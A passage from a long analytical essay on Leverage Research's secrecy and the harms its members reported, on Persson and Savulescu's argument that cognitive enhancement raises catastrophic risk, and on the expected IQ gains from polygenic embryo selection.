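Meanwhile, Leverage and its sister company Paradigm Academy were teaching people their techniques. By a rough internal estimate, they had lightly trained about 400 people by 2019 and worked in depth with about 60. Leverage therefore restricted publication much more than access, although people who learn a mental technique can teach it to their friends. In *Updates from Leverage Research*, published in September 2021, Hesketh-Rowe asked anyone harmed by Leverage's tools, or by "word-of-mouth copies" of them, to get in touch. Leverage was still preparing its list of the dangers, so people using these copies did not have it.

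### What the secrecy cost

Leverage could hardly advertise work that it wouldn't describe, so it searched other communities for suitable people and sent staff abroad to recruit. It wanted people who would stay through large changes in the group's view of the world and who could persist if outsiders opposed them. It acknowledges that these criteria ruled out many talented people and that the best candidates often lacked useful skills and experience. The secrecy probably also excluded people who insist on seeing the evidence before joining a project, and such people are more likely than most to notice when the research isn't working.

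Many of the recruits came from the rationalist community and from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Leverage contributed staff to a Centre for Effective Altruism summer programme and hired four of its 18 participants. It now attributes its conflict with effective altruists mainly to competition for staff, and its conflict with rationalists mainly to competition for donations. This is surely partly right, but secrecy made the conflict worse, because other organisations were losing people to a project whose results they couldn't inspect. In *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0*, Laurenson quotes a community member who saw many people drop "off the face of the Earth" once they joined. She also reports a local joke that Leverage, which the investor Peter Thiel had funded early on, was "Peter Thiel's MKUltra", after the CIA's illegal experiments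 in mind control.

Leverage also lost useful criticism by becoming secretive. It had at first published its evidence for Connection Theory, and readers debated it on LessWrong. According to one reader's later summary, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, asked what the theory predicted that ordinary cognitive science did not. Anders replied, roughly, that it made no general predictions of that kind, but that a detailed map of someone's beliefs allowed good predictions about that person. Another reader objected that detailed knowledge of a person helps with prediction whether or not the theory is true, and pointed to a similar but simpler theory.

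Leverage later took the Connection Theory material off its website, along with a long-term plan and a version of the site about saving the world. Hesketh-Rowe gave three reasons, none of which concerned misuse: readers had mistaken a framework worth exploring for a claim of literal truth, some had seen sinister intentions in the plan, and answering them all was slow and stressful. She thought the removal was a mistake that had only made people more curious. Leverage had also removed itself from the Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages. One reader told her that this looked like an attempt to stop others learning about Leverage and could hardly have been done to save time.

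Leverage had no official system for reporting research, and its researchers felt little pressure to publish, so its records were poor. Secrecy didn't make this inevitable, since weapons laboratories document their classified work. When staff later wanted to write up Leverage's work on argument mapping, they had to reconstruct it from memories, interviews and more than 40 documents. One researcher studied the history of psychology but never passed on the results, which Leverage still didn't have in 2023.

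### Intention research and the end of the project

In 2018 Leverage's psychologists began what they now call intention research. Leverage describes it as the study of subtle nonverbal communication and of how people's expectations affect what they convey to others and pick up from them. It grew out of attempts to reproduce surprising effects that bodywork and energy healing practitioners seemed to achieve.

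According to Leverage, the researchers made themselves more sensitive to such signals, and some of what they noticed was distressing. They seemed to be affecting one another badly without meaning to, and conflict grew. Leverage calls some of these effects psychogenic, meaning they arise in the mind. Ordinary suggestion would explain a good deal, since the researchers expected to influence one another, treated their own reactions as data, and often lived in the same building. Laurenson reports gossip from 2018 that people at Leverage compared their research sessions to séances and talked about "demons".

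The teams, already growing apart, now stopped cooperating. In early 2019 several researchers kept some of their findings from Anders or from the other teams. This was embarrassing because Leverage had studied coordination throughout and had hoped for a feedback loop in that work. Anders dissolved the project that June. Members got a month's notice and, in some cases, a little money to tide them over. Leverage blames inexperienced management and the breakdown between teams as well as intention research.

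### The harms, and the dispute over them

In October 2021 Zoe Curzi published an account of her time at Leverage between 2017 and 2019, in which she described substantial psychological effects from taking part in its research. Leverage accepts that she had bad experiences but disputes much of her account and what it implies about the project.

Leverage then held an inquiry led by Matthew Fallshaw, a Paradigm board member. LessWrong's *Leverage Research* page quotes the summary of his report. Fallshaw's team contacted 45 current and former members and interviewed 15. Almost all of the 15 described their time as positive overall, though most also recalled very difficult periods. Most disagreed with Curzi's general picture of Leverage but thought she was trying to be honest about her own experience and that others had had similar experiences. Fallshaw's team concluded that three to five of about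 43 members may have had very negative experiences overall, mostly towards the end.

That is between 7 and 12 per cent, and the true share could easily be higher. Thirty of the 45 people gave no interview, and Leverage acknowledged that they might include those with the worst experiences. People who had signed a secrecy agreement, or who still had friends in the group, might well have hesitated to confide in a board member of Leverage's sister company. The outside search for evidence was also biased. Oliver Habryka, Rob Bensinger and others offered $100,000 for information about Leverage, at first only for negative information.

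Cathleen, who ran Leverage's operations, wrote a much longer account in December 2021 called *In Defense of Attempting Hard Things*, which Leverage considers the most accurate so far. She defends the research and writes that many members came away believing in groundbreaking theories of how the mind works. She also acknowledges how badly the conflict and the break-up hurt some people, who had relied on Leverage for friends, income, romantic prospects and a chance to do good in the world, and stood to lose all of it at once. Another former member, writing anonymously, remembered kind colleagues and the best intellectual environment of their life, and said the worst part was the hostility from outside, including hate mail.

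These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because a group can be wonderful for most of its members and very bad for a few. Members who depend on it for nearly everything will find it hard to complain or leave. Fallshaw's inquiry identified seven mistakes that contributed to the harm, including disdain for conventional wisdom, too much faith in psychological solutions, and a lack of public engagement. Secrecy was part of that lack of engagement, and it kept away the outsiders most likely to object. A university ethics committee, for instance, can review an experiment only if the researchers describe it. But secrecy didn't cause the distress that intention research brought.

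### Whether secrecy protected weak research

Some critics on LessWrong went further and called the secrecy an excuse to avoid oversight and peer review. One argued that social science has no dangerous secrets, because only an organisation could put such findings to use, and organisations leak. The point about leaks fits what happened to Leverage's tools. The rest of the argument is too strong, since a fraudster or the leader of a small sect can use a psychological technique without much of an organisation. Another critic, in the comments on *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, gave Leverage about nine out of ten for distorting reality and two out of ten for output.

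Hesketh-Rowe replied in 2019 that most people without inside information should conclude that they didn't know whether the project had been a good use of resources. She said she didn't know either, although she had found the introspection tools useful and was optimistic. One reader found it jarring that an organisation that had hidden its work was now asking people to suspend judgement. A colleague of hers later pointed out that peer review arrived late in the history of science, but conceded that the early project had probably broken the older scientific norm of sharing findings with others interested in the same subject.

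That concession outweighs the defence. Even honest, intelligent researchers can be wrong for years without finding out if they share nothing. Other laboratories could test dual n-back, but nobody outside Leverage could test its training. Leverage has not published discoveries on the scale its members believed in, most likely because it didn't make any.

Leverage could still prove this wrong. Anders has bet $100 for charity that by October 2032 at least one paper based mainly on the early research will have 100 citations from people who never worked at Leverage. Leverage also planned to release Belief Reporting and basic charting to the public in early 2022, with warnings about their dangers, so other researchers could test its ideas. In January 2023 it still described them as tools it would be distributing.

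Leverage has become less worried about misuse. It says it relaxed its policy over the years as it came to understand the risks better, and it now considers human self-improvement "broadly safe to explore, in part because it is so difficult". The reasoning is that if 45 people who had organised their lives around starting a feedback loop couldn't do it, a malicious group is unlikely to manage it by surprise. The argument has some force, but by Leverage's own account the group was badly managed, so its failure is only weak evidence about what a better one could do. Leverage also maintains that people's minds are much more capable of improvement than one might think, which makes the difficulty less reassuring. "Safe" here has to mean safe for the world, since the people hurt at Leverage were the researchers themselves. Hesketh-Rowe wrote in 2021 that people often underestimate the risks of psychological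 experiments.

### Whether the worry was reasonable in 2012

There was some reason to take the danger seriously, because the trials that overturned the original dual n-back result had not yet come out and a large gain from training still seemed possible. A group that planned to spend years looking for a feedback loop would have been careless not to consider what would happen if it found one.

But the chance of success was small, and Leverage had good reason to know it. People have long tried to improve their own minds through meditation, religious discipline and psychotherapy. Many were able and strongly motivated, and some taught others to teach. If ordinary introspection could start a runaway loop, one of these traditions would probably have started one. Leverage could answer that none of them had its theory or methods, but every new school of psychology can say the same.

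The risk from "strategic actors" was a weaker reason for secrecy. Armies, advertisers and political parties already employ psychologists, so they would hardly have needed research from such a small group. They would have become interested only if Leverage had an unusually large effect to show, and it did not.

The worry about who would control the results was reasonable for a small group to discuss and plan for, but it didn't justify seven years of rules about what members could put online.

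### Whether the policy fitted it

Leverage adopted the policy too early, in April 2012. This was about two years before it developed Belief Reporting or decided to concentrate on training, so it was protecting something it had not yet found. It could have kept publishing ordinary results and agreed to withhold any technique that produced a large gain in a proper test. Instead, the policy discouraged the outside tests that would have shown whether Leverage had any technique that needed to be secret.

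Secrecy might keep a powerful method from outsiders, but it did nothing to stop insiders from misusing one. Leverage explains at length how it managed information but doesn't say who would have decided how to use a method that worked.

Anders is the obvious candidate for who would have controlled the results. He raised the money, did much of the recruiting, led the research and had the authority to close the project. But his control had limits, as he found when researchers stopped telling him about their work. If a technique is kept in people's heads, whoever has learned it controls it in practice, so a success in 2019 might have ended up with several hostile teams. The investors in Leverage's training company would presumably have wanted a say too, and the donors might have as well. Leverage says that a small number of technology entrepreneurs provided most of its donations in those years.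 *Crying Through the Walls*, a hostile commentary by Morris, names Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among the funders. Thiel and every other funder Laurenson approached declined to comment to her.

Leverage's record with ordinary influence is also worrying. When its leaders decided that other organisations were doing too little to build the effective altruism movement, they acted alone, running conferences and allying themselves with people who wanted faster growth. In 2019 Leverage apologised for this and said it should have kept trying to talk to the others. The stakes were low, and acting alone did limited harm. But the group had also chosen its members partly for their ability to persist against opposition. Although that persistence helps a researcher with an unpopular idea, it is worrying in someone who may soon have an advantage over everyone else.

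Independent trustees, or even one trusted outsider with full access and the right to publish a warning, would have dealt with this danger better than a rule about blogs. Leverage eventually adopted a similar safeguard. In 2021 it limited donations to $10,000 a year from an individual and $50,000 from an organisation, partly so that it would not grow faster than the public's understanding of its work. It makes rare exceptions. In January 2023 the only exception was the Thiel Foundation, which was giving $135,000 a year.

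## Persson and Savulescu's argument that cleverer people could do more harm

Leverage never said who its "strategic actors" were, but an earlier argument doesn't depend on who they are. In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008), the Oxford philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that once enough people are able to cause a catastrophe, one of them probably will. They concluded that making people cleverer adds to the danger unless people also become morally better.

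Savulescu was an unlikely person to warn that cleverer people could do more harm. As Fenton pointed out in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), he had earlier argued for a moral obligation to provide enhancements that improve people's lives.

### The argument step by step

The bioethicist John Harris (2010) quoted the paper's own five-part summary in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* before attacking it. Here is that summary in plainer words.

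1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. As science advances, smaller and smaller groups become able to harm millions of people, for example with biological weapons. Cognitive enhancement would speed science up.
3. Even if only a tiny fraction of people want to do this, a population of billions will contain some of them, unless humanity improves morally on a large scale.
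4. Nobody can bring about such an improvement now, or is likely to soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore "in one respect for the worse", and enhancement makes it worse still, until someone finds an effective means of moral enhancement and people use it.

Persson and Savulescu used "moral enhancement" to mean making people more altruistic and more just, with drugs or genetic changes if education wasn't enough. They considered the danger a reason not to support cognitive enhancement in the foreseeable future, but they acknowledged reasons in its favour and did not say which were stronger. They expected the research to go ahead anyway, and argued that research on moral enhancement had to accompany it. They thought moral enhancement should be compulsory once it was safe and effective, because the people who most need it are the least likely to volunteer.

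Persson and Savulescu worried about what enhanced people would discover, since others can use a discovery without being enhanced themselves, whereas Leverage feared outsiders obtaining the amplification method. A kind and brilliant biologist who publishes a result might help an ordinary murderer. Restricting the method to careful people would not prevent that unless they also withheld what they discovered with it.

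They also thought the danger could arise without drugs or implants. Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* quotes their remark that a single "satanic character" might soon be able to end all life on Earth through "traditional means alone", which mainly means education.

### How the danger grows with numbers

The step from "a tiny fraction" to "bound to be some" is a calculation. Suppose N people are able to cause a catastrophe, and each has a probability p of doing so in a given year. Each person refrains with probability 1 − p. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them refrain is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

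1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at one in a million, the results are these.

| People able to cause a catastrophe | Chance in one year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

As long as the yearly chance of harm is small, it roughly equals the number of people capable of causing the harm multiplied by each person's yearly chance of doing so, so ten times as many capable people would make the harm about ten times as likely.

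The formula also shows why Persson and Savulescu wanted compulsion. With a million capable people, p would have to fall a hundredfold to bring the yearly chance down to 1 per cent. Suppose a treatment makes people harmless and 90 per cent of them take it. If the other 10 per cent are a random sample, 100,000 people could still do harm and the yearly chance is still about 10 per cent. If they refused because they are hostile, the treatment barely reduces the yearly chance.

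The independence assumption is doubtful. If the million people belong to 100,000 groups that each decide as one, with the same one-in-a-million chance per group, the yearly figure drops from 63 to 10 per cent. Copycats push the figure up, because one attack can inspire more. People may also face the same obstacle. If there is an even chance that the weapon they all have in mind doesn't work, the figure for a million people falls to 32 per cent.

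Defences matter at least as much as the number of people capable of causing harm. A defence that stops 90 per cent of attempts reduces the danger as much as removing nine-tenths of those people, and one that stops 99 per cent reduces it tenfold again. Science improves defences as well as weapons, so the risk can fall even as the number of capable people grows.

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, fears "recipes for ruin", which are simple, cheap instructions that an ordinary person or small group could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, though Nielsen expects that people will eventually find some if research continues under present institutions. Whether a recipe is ruinous depends partly on what else exists, since a pathogen that devastates one population may do nothing to another that is already immune. Some recipes might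 be extremely hard to defend against whatever people do, and the only protection from those would be not to discover them. Nielsen also warns that intelligence augmentation, which some people hope will protect them from AI, could create new risks of misuse.

Nobody knows p either. Most terrorists have political aims that killing everyone would defeat. *Who shapes global risk?* gives the example of rebels who want to free their country and so have no use for a weapon that would destroy it. The people to worry about are those who would press a button that killed all humans, and some do exist. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to obtain weapons for killing nearly everyone, and the Irregular Warfare Initiative describes RISE, a Chicago group of the 1970s that planned to destroy humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few environmentally minded revolutionaries. But such groups are rare, and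 these two failed. If p is one in a billion, a million capable people produce a yearly chance of only 0.1 per cent.

The figure also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Persson and Savulescu switch rather freely between harming millions and ending all life, which far fewer people would do. In *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024) they accept that people rarely do harm for its own sake, but argue that people can cause terrible harm by mistake, or as a means or side effect of helping themselves and those close to them. That makes p larger than it would be if we counted only would-be murderers. Even if everyone means well, the person who most underestimates a danger may go ahead alone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

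### Whether harming is easier than benefiting

Persson and Savulescu's original example was the 2007 shooting at Virginia Tech, where a gunman killed 32 people in a couple of minutes. They wrote that one can almost never save 32 lives in that time. Harris called this "manifestly absurd". In December 2009 a passenger, Jasper Schuringa, tackled a man who was trying to set off a bomb on an airliner, and probably saved all 290 people aboard. Anyone who raises the alarm when a school catches fire may save as many. The eradication of smallpox still saves lives every year.

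In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), Persson and Savulescu answered that they meant people have more opportunities to do great harm than to do equally great good. Almost any driver could plough into a crowd today, but very few will ever get the chance to save as many people. Schuringa got that chance only because someone else had brought a bomb. Eradicating smallpox took ten years and had to cover every country, but they thought an attacker could start an epidemic far more quickly.

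They also compared a life to a house of cards, which stays up only while all or most of the cards are in place. A killer needs to remove just one. A rescuer protects one card on one occasion, so on their view the rescuer can't claim credit for all of the life that follows, and does less good than the killer does harm. This seems to be mostly a point about how to assign credit, which doesn't change how much the rescued person benefits.

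The comparison is more useful when applied to defence, because defenders have to block every route an attacker might choose. If there are 20 ways to destroy a city and the defenders have a 95 per cent chance of blocking each, independently of the rest, they have only a 36 per cent chance of blocking all 20. But Harris's smallpox example shows that a defence can be permanent, so the danger grows only if new threats appear faster than lasting defences, and neither side measures those rates.

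Persson and Savulescu's argument is stronger for the worst case. They define Ultimate Harm as an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever. No act of rescue can do as much good as this would do harm, because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue for ever. Harris more or less agreed when he wrote that there is no such thing as ensuring safety.

### The danger of not enhancing

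In the 2008 paper, Persson and Savulescu compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain. They said it would be "almost crazy" to enter. Science, they argued, would bring only small improvements to "our already high quality of life" while slightly raising the risk of death.

Fenton found this startling. Science could greatly help the many people whose lives are blighted by disease, disability or crop failure. Holding back science is also risky. Fenton's example was climate change, where cleverer scientists, economists and politicians might find a solution that present ones would miss. Harris added asteroids and new diseases, and pointed out that while people wait for moral enhancement, others will die of things that faster science could have prevented.

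As a rough illustration, suppose that existing threats carry a 1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe, and that enhancement would cut this to 0.8 per cent. If each person newly able to cause a catastrophe had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, about 2,000 such people would cancel out the reduction. If enhancement produced 100,000 of them, it would add nearly fifty times as much risk as it removed. Fenton is right that both the risks and the benefits need to be counted, but that doesn't establish which are greater.

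Fenton's other objection is harder to answer. Developing moral enhancement will require much more research, as Persson and Savulescu acknowledged, so slowing science would delay the remedy too. Gordon and Ragonese later made the same point in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*.

Persson and Savulescu replied to Harris that they had never recommended putting cognitive enhancement on hold, which they said would hardly be coherent given how urgently they wanted the science. They favoured both cognitive and moral enhancement, with some of the faster research directed at the latter. They went further than in 2008 by speculating that technological progress had become bad on the whole about half a century earlier, when it first made Ultimate Harm possible, and would remain so for as long as people couldn't handle it responsibly.

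Their position is easier to defend in this form, but it gives less guidance. They admit that moral enhancement will take time, "quite possibly too much time". If a strong method of cognitive enhancement arrives first, its owners will have to decide whether to use it, and the advice to pursue both kinds of enhancement doesn't help them.

The later book, *Unfit for the Future*, covers a wider range of threats. Andersson (2014), in *Moral Enhancement Won’t Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To*, says they include global warming, poverty and even liberal democracy, as well as terrorists. This changes the argument a good deal, because the danger of a lone attacker comes from the worst person in a million, while global warming comes from ordinary people who each do a little damage, so a modest improvement in the average person would help. By 2024 Persson and Savulescu were saying that cognitive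 enhancement might be necessary as well, so that people could better predict the consequences of what they do, which is quite close to Fenton's view.

### Whether cleverer people are less dangerous

Harris thinks cognitive enhancement is a kind of moral enhancement. Racism, for instance, rests largely on false beliefs and careless generalisation, and education has already reduced it. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) argues more generally that cognitive and moral enhancement are hard to separate, because certain moral goods are part of thinking well. If this is right, Persson and Savulescu's fear that people could become cleverer without becoming morally better is at least overstated.

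Persson and Savulescu reply that knowing what is right often isn't enough to make people do it. People are weak-willed, as Harris admits, and they can remain hostile to outsiders even after learning that their hostility has no rational basis.

Historical evidence gives Harris some support. Persson and Savulescu cite the psychologist Steven Pinker's estimate that twentieth-century wars would have killed two billion people, rather than 100 million, if they had killed the same share of the population as the wars of a typical tribal society. People's knowledge grew enormously over the same stretch of history, but so did states, courts and police forces, so the comparison can't show how much of the change came from better thinking. Neither Harris nor Persson and Savulescu give a figure for how violence or cooperation varies with a person's intelligence.

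Even a reliable statistic on ordinary crime would need careful interpretation. People convicted of violence tend to score below average on intelligence tests, but cleverer offenders may avoid conviction, and a bad childhood can both lower scores and encourage violence. Much violence is also impulsive, while building a weapon of mass destruction takes years of patient work. Evidence about cooperation is also hard to interpret, because cooperation helps a doomsday cult as much as a vaccine team.

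If enhancement makes ten times as many people capable of causing a catastrophe, p has to fall by 90 per cent to keep the risk the same. Suppose every 15 IQ points cut p by a fifth. A gain of 45 points would then cut it by about half, and the risk would still be about five times as high as before. Even if the enhanced people behaved better, unenhanced people could still use their discoveries to do harm.

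The argument for making people cleverer is stronger when the harm is accidental. Harris cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village will have its village idiots and that one could be too many. Moral enhancement does little about incompetence, and Persson and Savulescu agree that it wouldn't be sufficient. Cleverer people should make fewer mistakes at any given task, though they may also attempt more dangerous tasks.

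### The reversal test

Some opponents of enhancement may simply prefer things as they are. Psychologists call this preference status quo bias when it is irrational. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) describe an experiment in which researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, then let them swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had.

Under Bostrom and Ord's test, someone who thinks that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences should ask whether lowering it would have good ones. If they think lowering it would also be bad, they are claiming that the present level is better than the levels just above and below it. When a quantity can take many values, few of them are better than those on either side, so it would be a surprising coincidence if humanity's present level were one of them. The objector therefore needs to explain why it is, and if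 they can't, there is reason to suspect bias.

One possible explanation is that society has adapted to the abilities people have now. Schools, tax codes and games all suit those abilities. Bostrom and Ord answer that society would have to adjust only once, while the benefits would be permanent.

That answer works well for school timetables but less well for weapons. Safeguards against mass murder also suit present abilities, because they rely partly on weapons being hard to make. If abilities rose quickly, attackers might benefit before defenders caught up, and a society that didn't survive the transition would never get the permanent benefits. Lower intelligence would be dangerous too, since people still have to run the power stations and guard existing warheads. The present level would then be safer than a higher or lower one because people built the safeguards around it. This justifies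 caution about sudden changes but hardly a permanent ban, because safeguards can adapt to a slow rise.

Bostrom and Ord's second thought experiment, the Double Reversal Test, deals with the drawbacks of the transition itself. A poison in the water supply causes mild brain damage, and everyone takes a gene therapy that exactly makes up for it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people will gradually become cleverer than they ever were. It would be absurd to put more poison in the water to stop this. Bostrom and Ord argue that it would therefore also have been good to take the therapy if there had never been any poison. The story is persuasive partly because the gain is mild, gradual and shared by everyone, none of which would be true if a small group secretly gained 50 IQ points. Bostrom and Ord say that their original test is less conclusive about very large changes. *The reversal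 test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (Clarke, 2020) argues that this original test is useful in fewer circumstances than they think.

They also ask the reader to imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, an early relative of modern humans, debating whether to become as clever as people are now. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or nuclear weapons.

### Who would choose the morals

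Persson and Savulescu offer moral enhancement as a remedy for the general public's misuse of greater intelligence. But somebody has to decide which dispositions to strengthen, and a compulsory programme would give that small group a power over everyone else's motives that it could easily misuse.

Persson and Savulescu propose strengthening people's altruism and sense of justice. They think women generally have a greater capacity for altruism than men, and suggest using biomedical methods to make men more like women, or more like the men who already resemble women in empathy and aggression. *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity* defends a more modest standard, under which a treatment counts as moral enhancement if it makes a person more likely to consider someone else's welfare in one situation and no less likely to in any other.

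Most people would accept those aims in outline, but they may not agree on the dose. Harris points out that morality depends on some strong aversions, such as the one people feel towards a person who tortures those they love. Persson and Savulescu agree that some anger is necessary, in proportion to the offence. A government that controlled the treatment would have a motive to reduce its citizens' anger below that level, because angry citizens sometimes remove governments.

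Philosophers have not settled what the treatment should aim at. Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014) reviewed 85 articles in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* and found that one of the main disputes was whether agreement was possible. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, a 2025 plan for a review of arguments about using psychedelic drugs this way, still lists the lack of agreement about right and wrong as a fundamental objection.

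Harris's best-known objection is about freedom. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and argues that there is no virtue in doing what you must. Persson and Savulescu reply that treated people would act for the same reasons as the most moral people do today, and that nobody thinks those people are unfree. This reply is convincing for a treatment that merely makes someone more considerate, but less so for the "God Machine", an imaginary computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks the atrocious ones. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, defend the machine's restrictions as a justified way to protect victims. Even someone who accepts that defence would want to know who programs the machine, because the programmer decides what counts as atrocious.

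A voluntary scheme would concentrate less power. Gibson (2020), in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, reports that Persson and Savulescu have moved away from compulsion, and suggests that compulsion may be unnecessary. If bad behaviour spreads like a disease, treating enough volunteers could stop the spread, just as herd immunity protects unvaccinated people. This might work for everyday dishonesty or gang violence. It would do much less to stop a lone attacker, since one person may be enough to cause a catastrophe even when bad behaviour isn't spreading.

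Moral enhancement may also attract few volunteers. Andersson's title makes the point that it would fail for the same reason people want it. If people are too selfish to give up much for the climate, they may not take a drug that would make them give up more. The officials running a compulsory programme would start with the same faults as everyone else.

Those officials could also make their mistakes permanent. In their 2024 paper, Persson and Savulescu warn against locking in one set of values for a very long time, because people doing so in the eighteenth century would have locked in slavery. Compulsory moral treatment would be unusually effective at locking in values, since anyone who might later have objected would have been treated too.

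## Embryo selection and gene editing for intelligence, and who would control them

The enhancements Persson and Savulescu wrote about were mostly not for sale at the time, but some parents now pay for embryo selection. In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics, a New York start-up, announced a model that ranks a couple's embryos by predicted intelligence. It claimed a gap of 14 IQ points between the top and bottom embryos in a batch of ten, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). Embryo selection is one form of reprogenetics, technology that lets parents make genomic choices for future children. It currently gives a weak gain. Advocates such as tsvibt want extensions of it that would give a strong one, and the worry about control looks quite different for weak and strong gains.

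### From association study to embryo

The process starts with an association study, in which researchers gather DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people. At each of the many places where human genomes commonly differ, they check whether people with one variant score higher, on average, than people with the other. The typical difference is a small fraction of an IQ point.

They then add up these small effects into a polygenic score, multiplying each variant's estimated effect by the number of copies a person has (0, 1 or 2). Real scores use far more variants, but if there were only three, with effects of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3 points, someone with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third would score 0.3.

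To choose an embryo by its score, a couple goes through in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Hormones ripen several eggs at once, and an embryologist fertilises them, grows the embryos for about five days and takes a few cells from each. A laboratory reads the DNA in those cells, the company calculates the scores, and the couple chooses which embryo the clinic will transfer to the womb. Nobody alters the embryos' DNA, which differs because each parent passes on a random half of their genome to each one.

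Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* explains that clinics have tested embryos for single harmful mutations for over two decades. Scoring embryos for complex traits became possible only once laboratories could cheaply read the whole genome from a few cells and association studies were large enough to produce usable scores.

### How large the gain is

If a couple has several embryos and picks the one with the highest score, the expected gain over picking at random is

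expected gain = m × s.

Here m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, where n is the number of embryos. The value of m is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The term s is the standard deviation of the predicted trait value among sibling embryos.

s depends on how accurate the score is. If the score explains a share R of the variance in IQ across the population, its predictions have a standard deviation of 15√R points. But siblings resemble each other, and *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* points out that the genetic variance between them is only half of the variance in the population. So s = 15√(R/2).

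In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) used an idealised standard deviation of 7.5 points for predicted IQ among a couple's embryos, which would require a genetic score that explained half the variation in IQ. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would then give an expected gain of 1.54 standard deviations, or about 11.5 points, over choosing at random.

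Real scores are much less accurate. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used one that explained 4.3 per cent of the variance. They randomly paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men (the parents' sex doesn't affect the calculation) and simulated ten children for each of 500 pairs. The average gain was about 3 IQ points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five, close to what the formula gives.

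| Score | R | s (points) | Best of five | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | 4.3% | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Public score cited by tsvibt | 12% | 3.7 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Nucleus, 2026 (company claim) | 19% | 4.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's ideal | 50% | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 |

Nucleus's headline figure of 14 points is the difference between the best embryo and the worst, but a couple without scores would get an average embryo. Compared with an average embryo, the company itself claims a gain of about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five. These numbers match the formula, so any problem is in the 19 per cent figure.

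Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings in UK Biobank, a large British research database whose volunteers took a short reasoning test. The company then adjusted the result upwards because the test is unreliable. This is reasonable in principle, since an unreliable test makes a score look less accurate than it is, but the adjustment depends on an estimate of how unreliable the test is.

Truthout's *Reproductive Tech That Promises Smart Babies Is Peddling Soft Eugenics*, an opinion piece by a geneticist, makes the common objection that these scores are inflated because educated parents give their children both genes and a good environment. Testing on siblings helps answer this objection, because siblings share most of that environment and so it can't explain much of the difference between them. The objection applies more strongly to the 12 per cent figure in the table, which is for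 the whole population. The siblings in Nucleus's test all had European ancestry, so the claim doesn't cover families of other ancestries.

A week before the launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately tell which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. The watchdog could be right even if the company's average gain is real, because a score as accurate as Nucleus claims would pick the embryo with the higher eventual IQ from a pair about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

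The result for any one child is therefore very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues considered a case with average parents, ten embryos and a score that explains 15 per cent of the variation. The chosen child would have an expected IQ of 106, but 95 per cent of outcomes would fall between 88 and 125, and about one such child in four would still be below average. They also studied 28 large families with grown-up children, and in most of them the child with the highest score for height was not the tallest.

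Couples often have fewer than ten embryos to choose from, since a typical IVF cycle produces about five. Vesti.bg's *В търсене на „перфектното бебе“*, a Bulgarian news report, describes a scientist at Herasight, a rival screening company, who had two viable embryos after IVF with his wife. At Nucleus's claimed accuracy, choosing between two embryos gives an expected gain of 2.6 IQ points. Even with ten embryos, if the top one fails to implant, the expected gain from the second-best is about 4.6 points rather than 7.

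Better scores can increase the gain from embryo selection only up to a limit. Nucleus says its score captures about 62 per cent of the variance due to common genetic variants. If that is 19 per cent of the total variance, common variants can explain at most about 31 per cent, and a score that captured all of it would give a gain of 9 points with ten embryos. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis from 2016 and 2017, also put the upper bound at 9 points. Rare variants could raise the limit somewhat.

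Nobody has checked these predictions against the adult IQs of people selected this way as embryos. The oldest are only a little over five, according to City News Service's *Super babies?*. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, notes that most of the data come from modelling rather than clinical outcomes.

### What would make the method strong

The gain from selection grows slowly with the number of embryos. In Karavani and colleagues' approximation, choosing from 1,000 embryos gives only about 1.7 times the gain of choosing from ten. The exact expected maximum for 1,000 standard normal draws is 3.24, which makes the ratio 2.1. Eggs grown from stem cells could supply that many embryos, but one round of selection among them would raise Nucleus's claimed gain of 7 points only to about 15.

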